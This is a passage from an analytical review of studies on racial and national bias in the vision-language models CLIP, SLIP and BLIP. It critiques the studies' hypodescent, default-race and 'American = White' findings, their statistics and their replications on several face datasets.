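The study's second claim is that White is CLIP's default race, meaning that a picture's similarity to the person label correlates much more with its similarity to the White label than with its similarity to the other race labels. Wolfe and colleagues measured this correlation across the 21,000 pictures in each combination. They also reported standard deviations, which show how much each label's similarity varies from picture to picture.

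| Series | Correlation of person label with White label | Correlation of person label with minority label | Standard deviation: person | Standard deviation: White | Standard deviation: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian-White women | .81 | .13 | .006 | .008 | .025 |
| Black-White women | .75 | .33 | .008 | .010 | .019 |
| Latina-White women | .82 | .21 | .006 | .008 | .013 |
| Asian-White men | .60 | .11 | .006 | .007 | .028 |
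| Black-White men | .74 | .40 | .006 | .008 | .019 |
| Latino-White men | .64 | .33 | .006 | .007 | .014 |

The White label's correlation with the person label is between .60 and .82, while no minority label's correlation exceeds .40. As Black men's faces turn into White men's faces, average similarity to the Black label falls steadily, but average similarity to the White label hardly changes. Wolfe and colleagues infer that CLIP defines other races by how far they deviate from White.

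However, the correlations may add little to what the standard deviations already show. Suppose that a picture's similarity to any race label is its similarity to the person label plus an independent amount that depends on race. The first part would reflect things like sharpness or how much the picture looks like an ordinary portrait, and it would be the same for every race label. The correlation between the person label and a race label would then be:

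correlation = standard deviation of the person label ÷ standard deviation of the race label

With the table's figures, this formula gives correlations of .75 to .86 for the White label and .21 to .46 for the minority labels. These ranges are not far from the measured ones, although the formula overestimates most of the individual values and the standard deviations are heavily rounded. So the minority labels could have low correlations with the person label just because they respond strongly to race, even if "person" were built into all the race labels to the same degree. Wolfe and colleagues report the standard deviations as further support for their conclusion, not as a possible explanation of the correlations.

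Wolfe and colleagues argue that the White label responds so little when a face becomes more White because CLIP treats being White as the absence of a racial feature. This fits the high unmarked rate of White faces. But captions may seldom contain the phrase "a White person", and if CLIP learned the phrase poorly as a result, that could explain both findings even if CLIP doesn't treat White as the default.

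The correlations do not mean that White faces are closest to the text "a photo of a person". Average similarity to that text also stays almost level as a Black man's face turns into a White man's.

The study's first two findings overlap because similarity to the White label varies little across faces. If it is nearly constant, the choice between "Black" and "White" depends almost entirely on whether similarity to the Black label is above a fixed threshold. The position of that threshold determines whether CLIP seems to follow a one-drop rule.

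### Pleasant and unpleasant words

Wolfe and colleagues also scored each picture on the single-target association test, using unpleasant words such as "grief" and "disaster" and pleasant ones such as "love" and "rainbow". They then checked whether pictures closer to the minority label were also closer to the unpleasant words.

| Series | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black-White | .41 | .48 |
| Latino-White | .05 | .01 |
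| Asian-White | −.22 | −.43 |

For Black-White faces, unpleasantness rises with similarity to the Black label. The correlation for men is .48, so similarity to the Black label accounts for about 23% of the variation in unpleasantness between pictures. Wolfe and colleagues also report a correlation of .97, but they calculated it from the averages at the 21 steps, which removes nearly all the variation between individual faces.

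For the Asian-White series the sign is reversed, so faces closer to the Asian label were closer to the pleasant words. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that this may be linked to the stereotype of Asian Americans as a successful, well-behaved "model minority", but they say this needs further work. The Latino-White series shows almost no relationship. CLIP's link with unpleasantness is therefore specific to Black faces and does not extend to minority groups in general.

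In the Black-White male series, the average effect size was positive throughout, so even the faces at the White end were closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones. This may be because nobody in the portraits is smiling.

The word list makes the result for Black faces harder to interpret. It includes "jail", "prison", "assault", "murder" and "poverty", which are unpleasant but also part of common stereotypes about Black Americans. A model that linked Black faces only with crime and poverty would still score higher for unpleasantness in general. Separate scores for each word would show whether "stink" and "vomit" follow the same pattern. The researchers' check against human ratings doesn't help here, because it used pictures of many kinds of things. A test that distinguishes pictures of a war from pictures of a family outing may still respond to something other than pleasantness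 when it compares two faces.

### What else could move the midpoint?

The hypodescent result could also arise because one label scores higher than the other for every face, mixed or not. Wolfe and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. In the invented example below, similarity to the Black label falls steadily across a series of pictures. The last two columns differ only in that similarity to the White label is 0.009 higher for every picture.

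| Black share of the blend | Black label | White label | Winner | White label + 0.009 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.290 | 0.260 | Black | 0.269 | Black |
| 75% | 0.280 | 0.261 | Black | 0.270 | Black |
| 50% | 0.270 | 0.262 | Black | 0.271 | White |
| 25% | 0.260 | 0.263 | White | 0.272 | White |
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.264 | White | 0.273 | White |

The labels tie when the face is about 32% Black in the first model, which looks like hypodescent, and at about 52% in the second. Both models respond to mixed faces in the same way, and neither has a special rule for them. They differ only in how well "a photo of a White person" matches faces in general.

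CLIP favours some labels over others. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) reports that it chooses some categories far too often and others far too rarely on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and attributes this mostly to confusion between similar categories. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023) instead attributes the bias to the training data, in which some concepts are much more common than others. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024) treats it as a prior probability that each label carries over from training, and corrects for it. If that account is right, then with CLIP's scaling factor of 100, the offset of 0.009 in the example would correspond to one label being about 2.5 times as common as the other in training. None of these studies looked at race labels, but a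 difference of that size between "Black person" and "White person" seems plausible.

An offset that makes the White label score too low would also help to explain why CLIP mislabels so many of the White faces in FairFace, the puzzle that started the study. A rule about mixed ancestry doesn't obviously explain this, because those faces are not blends. An offset would also fit another result from Radford and colleagues, who added labels such as "thief" and "suspicious person" to the race labels. CLIP chose a crime-related label for 24.9% of the White faces, more than for any other group, as one would expect if the White labels scored too low. But the figure for Indian faces was almost as high, at 24.4%, so a low-scoring White label can't fully explain the result.

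A constant offset between the two texts can't explain the gender difference either, because the researchers used the same texts for Asian-White women and Asian-White men. CLIP labels most of the women's faces Asian down to a mix of about 20% Asian, while for men the two labels tie at about 52%. The faces, or how CLIP responds to them, must also differ by gender.

One way to distinguish a one-drop rule from an offset would be to adjust the White label until CLIP is equally accurate on unmixed White and unmixed minority faces, then retest the blends. If CLIP still assigned the minority label at the midpoint, the case for hypodescent would be much stronger.

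The White label could score low partly because "white" is also a colour, and CLIP converts all text to lower case. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested how CLIP labels the colour of simple shapes on plain backgrounds. When the shape was colourful and the background was white, grey or black, CLIP chose the shape's colour 91% of the time. It rarely chose "white", "grey" or "black" if another colour was present. This could weaken the White label for a face, but it might weaken the Black label too. In the Asian-White and Latino-White series, only the White label would be weakened, which would fit the order of the results for women but not for men. The evidence is indirect, since Arias and colleagues used geometric shapes and a different type of image encoder. Wolfe and colleagues say that other labels might give other results, and they defend theirs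 as by far the most common terms for each group in English books, but they don't mention that "white" is also a colour.

The blends are also open to doubt, because a point halfway between two faces in the generator's numbers may not look halfway between them to a person. Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may lighten skin if its training data contained mostly White faces, and they report that experts inspected several thousand images and found them suitable. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, checked a sample of that training data and classed 69% of the faces as White and 4% as Black. They also found that pulling generated faces towards the average made them Whiter. At a medium setting, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to zero.

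Blending two faces may have a similar effect, because the midpoint between two faces usually lies closer to the average than either face does. The half-and-half pictures would then look more than half White, and CLIP's preference for the minority label would be more striking than the percentages suggest. The direction of this error is a guess, and it is less clear for Asian and Latino faces. Asking people to rate the blends would show whether the guess is right. Using the photographs of multiracial people in an expansion of the University of Chicago database would avoid the generator.

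Ho and colleagues' face experiments have the same weakness, but their other experiments don't. In the first of those, participants read about a child's grandparents and saw no picture, so the researchers knew when a child was exactly half one race and half another. The CLIP study has no such experiment, and its evidence for hypodescent comes entirely from the blended faces.

Finally, as Wolfe and colleagues point out, the result depends on having only two labels. When they added "multiracial", "biracial" and "mixed race" to the labels for the Black-White male series, the intermediate faces were on average closest to "mixed race". Similarly, in earlier studies that Chen et al. review, White Americans who had the option "Multiracial" chose it for a slim majority of ambiguous faces.

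But similarity to the "mixed race" label was higher for faces near the Black end of the series and lower for faces near the White end, much like similarity to the Black label. CLIP's use of the label therefore doesn't show that it detects a mixture, which would make similarity peak near the middle and fall off on both sides. Wolfe and colleagues take the actual pattern as further evidence that CLIP measures distance from White. The pattern could also come from captions, if people use "mixed race" mainly for those who don't look White.

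## Do CLIP, SLIP and BLIP all associate being American with being White?

All three models link being American with being White in some ways, but they agree on the direction of only half the comparisons in Wolfe and Caliskan's association tests. In each model, White faces are more strongly associated with words such as "we" than Asian faces are, and Asian and Latino faces are closer than White faces to a sentence about immigrants. The models disagree about Black faces, and on one trait SLIP gives the opposite result from CLIP and BLIP. Wolfe and Caliskan also asked BLIP whether the people in the portraits were American, had it caption the portraits, and used CLIP to guide an image generator.

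### Who seems American to Americans?

The tests come from *American = White?* (2005), a set of six studies by the psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji. Participants expressed strong support for equality between ethnic groups, but on implicit tests, which measure how quickly people pair things, they linked "American" more closely with White Americans than with African Americans or Asian Americans. In two of the studies, participants openly rated a minority group as more American than White people, but the implicit tests showed the reverse. Asian American participants also showed the bias, but African American participants did not.

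In one test, participants paired American symbols more easily with the names of White Europeans than with those of African Americans and Asian Americans. Familiarity with actual Americans can't easily explain that result.

Later work by Linda Zou and Sapna Cheryan suggests that American racial stereotypes vary by status and foreignness. In their model, people see White Americans as high in status and American, Black Americans as low in status but relatively American, Latino Americans as low in status and foreign, and Asian Americans as foreign but higher in status than the other two minorities. If so, a test of foreignness should separate White faces from Asian and Latino faces more than from Black faces.

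*Cognitive underpinnings and ecological correlates of implicit bias* (2025) reports that an implicit association of White people with "American" and Asian people with "foreign" predicted how US counties voted on 18 immigration-related ballot initiatives.

### How SLIP and BLIP differ from CLIP

SLIP learns two tasks at once, as Mu, Kirillov and colleagues explain in *SLIP* (2021). It matches images with captions, as CLIP does, and it learns to give similar embeddings to two randomly altered versions of the same image. The second task needs no text and is known as self-supervision. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of the errors on both tasks. The captions are English titles and descriptions from Flickr.

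BLIP learns to match images with captions in a shared space, to process an image and a text together and judge whether they belong together, and to write captions word by word. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) also describes a way to clean up text from the web. One copy of the model writes new captions for web images, and another removes any caption, old or new, that doesn't seem to fit its image. In one example, the original text was "in front of a house door in Reichenfels, Austria", and the new caption was "a potted plant sitting on top of a pile of rocks". The new caption describes what is visible but omits the place name, and losing such names could matter for a test about nationality.

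| | CLIP | SLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text pairs | 400 million | 15 million | 129 million |
| Texts | Web captions | Flickr titles and descriptions | Web captions, captions by paid annotators and, for some checkpoints, captions by the model |
| Tasks in training | Matching | Matching, self-supervision | Matching, judging pairs, writing captions |
| Width of image patches | 32 pixels | 16 pixels | 16 pixels |
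| Text encoder | Small version of the language model GPT-2 | CLIP's smallest text encoder | The language model BERT |
| Pairs per batch | 32,768 | 4,096 | 2,880 |

### "We", "they" and three American traits

Devos and Banaji's test of belonging used three words on each side: "we", "our" and "ourselves" against "they", "other" and "themselves". Wolfe and Caliskan expanded each list to eight words to get statistically reliable results. They added "ours", "us", "familiar", "similar" and "here" to the "we" list, and "their", "theirs", "them", "others" and "there" to the "they" list.

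Wolfe and Caliskan also used three traits that participants in the earlier research had named as most central to being American: being patriotic, being born in the country, and treating everyone equally. They represented each trait with one sentence. For patriotism, they used "a photo of someone who is patriotic", and for equality, "a photo of someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally". For birth in the country, they tested the opposite, with "a photo of someone who is an immigrant to America".

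The table gives the effect sizes for the portraits in the Chicago Face Database. A positive number means that White faces lean more towards the "we" words, or lie closer to the sentence, than the other group's faces do. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

| Test | White compared with | CLIP | SLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words | Asian | .46 | .64 | .51 |
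| | Black | −.01* | .49 | .34 |
| | Latino | .45 | −.49 | .65 |
| Patriotic | Asian | .28 | .35 | .56 |
| | Black | .52 | 1.23 | .32 |
| | Latino | .62 | .15* | .29 |
| Immigrant | Asian | −1.19 | −1.06 | −1.03 |
| | Black | −.22 | .12* | −1.50 |
| | Latino | −1.41 | −1.71 | −1.38 |
| Treats everyone equally | Asian | −1.31 | .84 | −.97 |
| | Black | −1.96 | 1.05 | −3.10 |
| | Latino | −.37 | .05* | −1.09 |

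The immigrant sentence gives the clearest result shared by all three models. Asian and Latino faces lie closer to it than White faces do, and all six effect sizes are above 1. If the similarities in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen Asian or Latino portrait would be closer to the sentence than a randomly chosen White one 77% to 89% of the time. For Black faces, the effect is small in CLIP and absent in SLIP, as Zou and Cheryan's account predicts, but large in BLIP.

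The association between "we" and being White is weaker. A White portrait would lean more towards the "we" words than an Asian portrait 63% to 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Wolfe and Caliskan write in their introduction that White people are consistently closer to the in-group words than Asian, Black or Latino people across the three models. Two of the nine comparisons contradict this. CLIP shows no difference between White and Black faces, and in SLIP, Latino faces lean more towards "we" than White faces do.

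White faces are closer to the patriotism sentence in all nine comparisons, although one result is not significant and several others are small. With 36 comparisons in the table, about two would reach the usual significance threshold by chance, so the weaker effects should be treated with some caution.

A model might place White faces slightly closer to any sentence that begins "a photo of someone who". Wolfe and Caliskan did not include a neutral sentence to check this, but comparing the traits with each other helps. In eight of the nine comparisons, White faces are closer to the patriotism sentence and the other group's faces are closer to the immigrant sentence. A general tendency to place White faces closer can't produce both results. The exception is SLIP's comparison of White and Black faces, where White faces are closer to all three sentences.

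### What do these sentences measure?

The immigrant result may partly reflect a real difference between groups. Asian and Latino residents of the United States are more likely than White residents to be immigrants, and the models could have learned this from captions on the web. It would still be a mistake to apply the group average to an individual. The volunteers in the database were all recruited in the United States, but some may have been born elsewhere.

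The sentence about equality is harder to interpret. In CLIP and BLIP, White faces are much further from it than the other groups' faces are, and Wolfe and Caliskan point out that Americans also see White people as less egalitarian. But the sentence contains the words "all races and backgrounds". If captions mention race mainly when the people pictured aren't White, CLIP and BLIP could be matching non-White faces with those words rather than with the idea of fairness, which would be another form of markedness.

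Even if the sentence does measure fairness, the result fits poorly with the paper's title. Participants named equal treatment as a core American trait, so a model that equated "American" with "White" should place White faces nearer to the sentence. SLIP does, but CLIP and BLIP do the opposite. Wolfe and Caliskan count the CLIP and BLIP result as agreement with human stereotypes. That is reasonable, but it is evidence that the models have learned what Americans think of White people, not that they associate being American with being White.

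BLIP's effect of −3.10 for Black faces is also this large partly because it is calculated with the pooled standard deviation. If it were calculated with the overall standard deviation instead, assuming groups of equal size, it would be about −1.7, which is still very large.

The "we" test doesn't mention America. In people, it measures which group the participant belongs to, and Devos and Banaji's participants found it easier to pair "we" with faces of their own ethnic group. A model has no ethnic group, so its result presumably depends on which faces appeared with first-person captions. The word "us" may accidentally bring in the country, because CLIP converts all text to lower case, which makes "us" and "US" identical to its text encoder. Repeating the test without "us" would show whether this matters.

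### Matching faces with states

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether the models associate US states with the people who live there. They drew 108 portraits from each of the four groups, ranked all 432 by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in [STATE]", and calculated each group's share of the top 108. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, then compared the average shares with 2019 census figures.

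The table shows how strongly the model's share for each group correlates with that group's share of the population. The last column gives R², the proportion of variation that a linear model with all four groups accounts for.

| Model | Asian | Black | Latino | White | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | .75 | .90 | .81 | .84 | .74 |
| BLIP | .72 | .70 | .58 | .71 | .54 |
| SLIP | .43 | .42 | .57 | .53 | about .33 |

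These are strong correlations for a test that uses only a face and the name of a state. They also show that the models' association between American and White does not apply equally to every state. If it did, the models would return mostly White faces for all the states, and the correlations would be close to zero.

The models return a smaller share of White faces, and larger shares of Black and Asian faces, than the census records. Wolfe and Caliskan take this as a sign that the link between "White" and "American" doesn't simply come from White people being the largest group. However, random rankings would also produce this pattern. Each group supplies a quarter of the portraits, so random rankings would return about 25% White faces for every state, although White people are a majority in most states.

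Wolfe and Caliskan also compared the results with Implicit Association Test scores from volunteers on a website. In states for which CLIP and BLIP returned more Black faces, White residents showed more racial bias on average. The correlation was .64 for CLIP and .69 for BLIP, compared with .60 for the actual Black share of the population. They suggest that White people may be more biased where they feel their position as the typical resident is threatened, and that the models' results reflect this better than census figures do.

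The difference between these correlations is too small to support that claim. A standard test for comparing two correlations across the same 51 places gives a t-value of about 0.8 for CLIP and 1.1 for BLIP, short of the roughly 2 needed for significance. The models' shares may predict bias only because they follow the census shares.

### Does more training data explain the differences?

The models rank in the same order by R² as by training set size, with CLIP highest and SLIP lowest. Wolfe and Caliskan note this and expect CLIP to reflect society's associations better than SLIP because its training set is larger. This makes sense, since a model needs many captions to learn the demographics of a state like Wyoming.

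But three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and they differ in much more than the amount of data. The search terms used to build CLIP's training set came from Wikipedia and probably include the names of all the states. SLIP learned from what Flickr users wrote about their photographs. The BLIP checkpoint used for the embeddings had extra training on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions that describe what is in the picture. Any of these differences could affect how much a model learns about places.

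The results for individual groups don't closely follow the amount of training data either. BLIP trained on more than eight times as many pairs as SLIP, but their correlations for Latino faces are almost the same (.58 and .57). CLIP trained on three times as many pairs as BLIP and does only slightly better for Asian faces.

The association tests have the same problem. SLIP's results for Latino faces and "we", and for the sentence about equality, could come from its Flickr captions, its small training set or its self-supervision. SLIP may also represent long sentences poorly. Mu and colleagues report that a SLIP model of this size, with a shorter training run than Wolfe and Caliskan's checkpoint, labeled 42.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while OpenAI's best CLIP model reached 76.2%. A model that represents a sentence badly can still produce a large effect size, because it may place the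 sentence slightly but consistently closer to one group of faces for no meaningful reason.

Mu and colleagues had also trained plain CLIP models on SLIP's 15 million pairs, with the same image encoders, so a better comparison was already possible. If such a model gave the same unusual results as SLIP, self-supervision could not be the cause, and the training data would be the most likely explanation. If its results resembled those of OpenAI's CLIP, self-supervision would be the most likely cause.

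CLIP, SLIP and BLIP all place Asian and Latino faces closer to the immigrant sentence. This agreement is more informative than the models' disagreements, because it means the result can't depend on a peculiarity of OpenAI's private data or on any one way of training. SLIP's result is stronger evidence of this than BLIP's, since CLIP helped select most of BLIP's training data.

However, Wolfe and Caliskan tested all three models on the same 597 portraits and few sentences. If the Asian and White portraits differ in some way other than race, or if a sentence measures something other than what they intended, every model could show the same misleading result. Testing more models on the same portraits and sentences wouldn't fix this. They also tested only one set of embeddings per model, so we don't know how much retraining a model would change the results.

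### Asking BLIP who is American

BLIP can answer questions about a picture, so Wolfe and Caliskan showed it each portrait and asked, "Is this person an American?"

| Group | Answered "yes" | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| White | 96.7% | 177 of 183 |
| Black | 68.5% | 135 of 197 |
| Latino | 61.1% | 66 of 108 |
| Asian | 2.8% | 3 of 109 |

This is the study's starkest result, and readers can interpret it without effect sizes. The portraits are so uniform that the answers must depend on the people's faces and hair or on small differences between the photographs. BLIP can produce answers such as "I don't know", but it answered "yes" or "no" every time.

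BLIP outputs a single answer, so a small difference in probability can become a large difference in its answers. The gap between 96.7% and 2.8% therefore doesn't show how confident the model was. If "yes" had a probability of 55% for every White face and 45% for every Asian face, and BLIP always gave the likelier answer, the result would be "yes" for 100% of the White faces and 0% of the Asian faces. This may be why the answers look so much more extreme than BLIP's effect of .51 on the "we" words. The answers still matter more than the probabilities to people who use the model.

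People make similar judgments. *Do You See What I See?*, a survey of 1,811 people, found that respondents who were shown pictures of faces saw people who looked Latino or Asian as less American than others. In BLIP's answers, by contrast, the Latino rate is close to the Black rate, and only the Asian rate is near zero.

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, found that BLIP-2, a later model, matched 67% of White faces with the United States. This result looks similar but is harder to interpret, because they used a different list of countries for each race, and the lists for Asian faces didn't include the United States.

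Wolfe and Caliskan then asked BLIP, "What state does this person live in?" For images of White people, the answer was always a US state, most often New York (65.0%) or Ohio (29.0%). For Asian people, the most common answers were China (53.2%) and California (33.9%), and for Latino people they were California (63.9%) and New York (26.9%). For Black people, South Carolina and New York each made up 46.7% of the answers, and South Africa made up 3.1%.

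BLIP therefore placed nearly all the Latino people in a US state but called only 61.1% of them American. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that, in these models, being American involves more than living in the United States. That may be right, but the two answers don't strictly conflict, since many people live in the country without being citizens. The wording of the second question also makes a US state a likely answer, whatever the answer to the first would be, so China is a much more surprising answer.

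### Whose race does BLIP mention?

The captions test whether BLIP mentions race without being asked. BLIP picks each word of a caption at random from the most likely candidates, and a setting called top-p controls how many candidates it picks from. At .5, it picks from only the few words that together make up half the probability, and at .9 it picks from many more. Wolfe and Caliskan used five settings from .5 to .9 because almost every caption below .5 was similar to "a photo of a man wearing a grey shirt".

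Depending on the setting, 12.8% to 36.7% of BLIP's captions for Asian people mentioned their race, as did 2.0% to 18.3% of its captions for Black people. Its captions never mentioned the race of White people, and they mentioned race for Latino people only when they mislabeled them as Asian or Black.

BLIP's captions are good evidence of markedness, and in one respect they are better evidence than the label test on CLIP. That test used a fixed list of labels, so White faces could have gone unmarked just because "a photo of a White person" scores low. BLIP wasn't limited to a list and could have described people in any words. Its captions also show what a user would read. We can't tell from them whether BLIP leaves out "White" because it treats being White as normal or because the word was rarely used for people in its training data, though the result for the user is the same.

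When BLIP's captions mentioned the race of Black people, they used "African American" 92.9% of the time. They always described Asian people as "Asian" and never as "Asian American". This fits the view of Asian Americans as foreign, but it may also just reflect ordinary usage, since "African American" is a common term and "Asian" is the usual short form of "Asian American". Some captions used the offensive term "oriental" for Asian and Latina women. Others falsely described Black people as having afros or dreadlocks, or men in grey T-shirts as wearing black ties.

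### Making "an American person"

For the last test, Wolfe and Caliskan used CLIP to guide the image generator VQGAN. The program starts with a portrait from the database and measures its cosine similarity to the text "an American person". It then changes the image slightly to raise the similarity, and repeats this 200 times. To track skin tone, they measured the average brightness of a small square on the forehead.

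For portraits of Black people, brightness rose by 35% over the first 80 steps, from 134.84 to 181.89. The paper's abstract presents this as evidence that CLIP links "American" with light skin. But the foreheads of White people also became brighter:

| Starting portrait | Largest increase in brightness | Increase relative to White portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 35% | about 17% |
| Latino | 20.4% | about 4% |
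| White | 15.7% | – |
| Asian | 13% | about −2% |

The last column shows that if we treat the 15.7% for White people as a general effect of the process and divide it out, about half of the increase for Black people and most of the increase for Latino people disappear. Asian people's foreheads brightened slightly less than White people's, even though BLIP almost never called Asian people American.

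The rest of the increase for Black people may also have a simple cause. A darker forehead has more room to brighten, and the same gain is a larger percentage of a lower starting value. A gain of 30 points is a 22% increase from 135, but only 15% from 200. The generator may also favour certain tones regardless of the text, since this version was trained on paintings. Wolfe and Caliskan chose it because versions trained on photographs often left out the eyes or nose.

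The figures for White people are consistent with the text having an effect. If CLIP links "American" with light skin, the generator would lighten everyone, including people who are already White. Some details fit this explanation. Brightness fell at first for Asian and Black people, and rose only after the first ten steps. From about the eightieth step, the generator added flags and bald eagles, so it was clearly responding to the word "American". After the hundredth step, a flag or long blonde hair often covered the forehead, and the measurement no longer showed skin tone.

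Wolfe and Caliskan also tried the text without a starting portrait. They write in their introduction that this produced White people with blonde hair, but they report in their appendix that most of the images showed flags, eagles or the word "American". The few people who appeared were White and mostly blonde, and the results were too inconsistent for them to draw any numerical conclusion.

The experiment varied the starting portrait but not the text. Running the generator on the same portraits with "a person", "a Nigerian person" and "a Swedish person" would show how much of the lightening depends on the word "American".

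## How much do the results depend on the photographs and the wording?

The racial gap in the person-label test also appears with other faces. Hausladen and colleagues repeated the test with Wolfe and Caliskan's checkpoint on two collections of photographs and one set of computer-made faces. On all three sets, CLIP ranked the person label above the White label for between a third and just over half of the White faces, but it seldom ranked the person label above the matching race label for Black or Asian faces. The study did not replicate the gap between men and women. The computer-made faces closest to texts such as "a photo of a person" were of Asian women, which fits poorly with the idea that White is CLIP's default race.

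### Changing one thing at a time

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, argue that tests on existing collections of photographs confuse the bias of the algorithm with the bias of the collection. Their remedy is to generate faces that differ only in chosen ways. Hausladen and colleagues used a later set of this kind, which they call CausalFace. Hao Liang, Pietro Perona and Guha Balakrishnan had made it with an image generator, as follows:

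1. Generate 100 starting faces.
2. Turn each one into six people, an Asian, a Black and a White man and woman, with facial proportions, clothing and background as similar as possible.
3. Make 29 more versions of each person: nine that vary age, nine that vary the smile, seven that vary the lighting and four that turn the head.

This gives 100 × 6 × 30 = 18,000 pictures. Nine people rated each picture on each attribute to check that the changes had worked and that the person still looked like the same person.

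The pictures aren't perfectly controlled. Backgrounds are lightest behind the Asian faces and darkest behind the White ones, and all 18,000 pictures were made from only 100 starting faces. Age varies for only one combination of expression, lighting and pose, so we can't tell from them how an old face with a broad smile would score.

Hausladen and colleagues used 38,744 photographs from FairFace and 14,630 from UTKFace, another collection labelled by age, gender and race. They kept only photographs of people aged 20 or over who were labelled Asian, Black or White.

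### The person label against one race label

The table gives the unmarked rates. Hausladen and colleagues call the unmarked rate "markedness", so a group with high markedness in their paper is an unmarked group.

| Group | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.15% | 54.12% | 32.58% |
| Black | 1.00% | 3.92% | 2.89% |
| Asian | 0.05% | 3.88% | 4.07% |
| Male | 2.90% | 0.00% | 20.84% |
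| Female | 6.63% | 0.00% | 11.59% |

These rates come from an easier test than the one in 2022. Wolfe and Caliskan counted a face as unmarked for race only if the person label matched it better than all seven race labels did. Here, the person label only had to match better than the label for the face's own group. Suppose a White man's face matches "a photo of a Middle Eastern person" best, "a photo of a person" second and "a photo of a White person" third. He was marked under the old rule and is unmarked under the new one. A person label that matches better than all seven race labels also matches better than any one of them, so with the same photographs and texts, the new rates must be at least as high as the old ones.

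For White faces in FairFace, the rate rose from 47.9% to 54.12%. This small rise suggests that most of the White faces marked in 2022 matched the White label, and not just some other group's label, better than the person label. The comparison is rough because Wolfe and Caliskan included children.

The new test also has a higher baseline, because the person label would win half the time by chance, compared with one time in eight in 2022. At 51% and 54%, CLIP therefore has hardly any preference between "person" and "White person" for White faces. On UTKFace, it preferred the White label for two-thirds of White faces. Hausladen and colleagues write that CLIP prefers the unspecified text on all three sets, but their UTKFace figure contradicts this.

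The contrast with other groups is much more stable. Even on UTKFace, where the gap between the White and Asian rates is narrowest, the White rate is eight times the Asian rate. On CausalFace, the person label was the better match for about three of the 6,000 Asian pictures and about 3,070 of the 6,000 White ones. The Asian and White versions of each picture show the same clothes and expression, so neither can explain a gap of this size. This addresses a serious objection to the 2022 result, that the settings of its photographs probably differed by race. The objection that "a photo of a White person" may be a poorly fitting text remains, because the new test also uses the word "White".

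The level of the White rate, however, differs by more than 20 percentage points between two collections of real photographs, with the same model and method. UTKFace shows faces in close-up, but cropping probably isn't the reason, because Hausladen and colleagues cropped the CausalFace pictures in the same style and still got 51%. The 47.9% therefore describes CLIP's behaviour on FairFace, not a fixed property of the model.

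### The gender result

On UTKFace, men go unmarked for gender nearly twice as often as women, much as in the 2022 study, but on CausalFace women go unmarked more than twice as often as men.

The zeros for FairFace are harder to understand. Wolfe and Caliskan had found rates well above zero in the same collection, and the easier test should have raised them. Leaving out children can't fully explain the drop, because even for women in their thirties, who got a gender label most often, the person label had ranked first 8.5% of the time.

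The gender texts may have differed. If Hausladen and colleagues compared the person label with "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", instead of the stilted "male person" and "female person", the person label would probably lose more often. But then it is odd that it won for a fifth of the men in UTKFace. Alternatively, one of the calculations may contain a mistake. Hausladen and colleagues mention that the rates drop on FairFace but don't explain why. Two results support the claim that CLIP leaves men's gender unnamed more often than women's, one counts against it, and one remains unexplained.

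### Which faces are closest to "a person"?

Hausladen and colleagues also compared the 100 basic portraits from each of the six groups with neutral sentences that name no trait, such as "a photo of a person". Portraits of Asian women were significantly more similar to these sentences than those of every other group, and portraits of Black men were significantly less similar, though the differences were small.

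Even so, CLIP almost never scores the person label above the Asian label for an Asian face, because a face can be very close to the person label and even closer to a race label.

A small experiment on FairFace also shows that closeness to a label and preference for it can differ. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compared the CLIP similarity to "person" of 50 Latino and 50 White faces, hand-picked to balance age and gender, and found no significant difference. But in the 2022 label test on the same collection, the person label scored highest far more often for White faces than for Latino ones. With only 50 faces in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in closeness. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.16, and the threshold for significance was about 0.27.

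In a test that works like an image search, Hausladen and colleagues ranked faces by descriptions such as "this is a friendly person" and looked at the top 1,000. On CausalFace, Asian faces appeared about twice as often as they would in a balanced ranking, White faces about half as often, and Black faces less than 40% as often. On FairFace, White faces appeared in proportion and Black faces about a quarter as often as in a balanced ranking. Black faces came last on all three image sets. White isn't the default race in these results if the default is the race whose faces come first in a search for people.

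What an image generator draws when nobody specifies a race is a different question. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites work by Ghosh and Caliskan, who found that pictures of "a person" from the generator Stable Diffusion most resembled light-skinned Western men. This doesn't contradict the result for Asian women, since a generator's output also depends on the pictures it was trained on.

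Head angle and other visual features, as well as race and gender, affect how close a face is to "a person". Similarity to this neutral text is highest when the face looks straight at the camera, and it falls as the head turns. Across the 100 starting faces, the similarities for any two groups' versions correlated at between 0.26 and 0.66, so features that the versions share, such as background, hairstyle or face shape, must also affect the similarity.

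### What goes into a similarity score

The arrangement of CLIP's embeddings helps explain why closeness and preference diverge. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined ViT-B/32 using photographs and captions from COCO. They found that images and texts occupy separate regions of the space, neither centred on zero. Within each region, common concepts lie closer to the average embedding than rare ones.

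Levi and Gilboa trace this to training. A caption such as "a man in a street" fits many pictures in a batch, but the training objective counts only one as correct. The model can reduce its loss by placing common things near the average embedding, where they are moderately similar to many others but not very similar to any.

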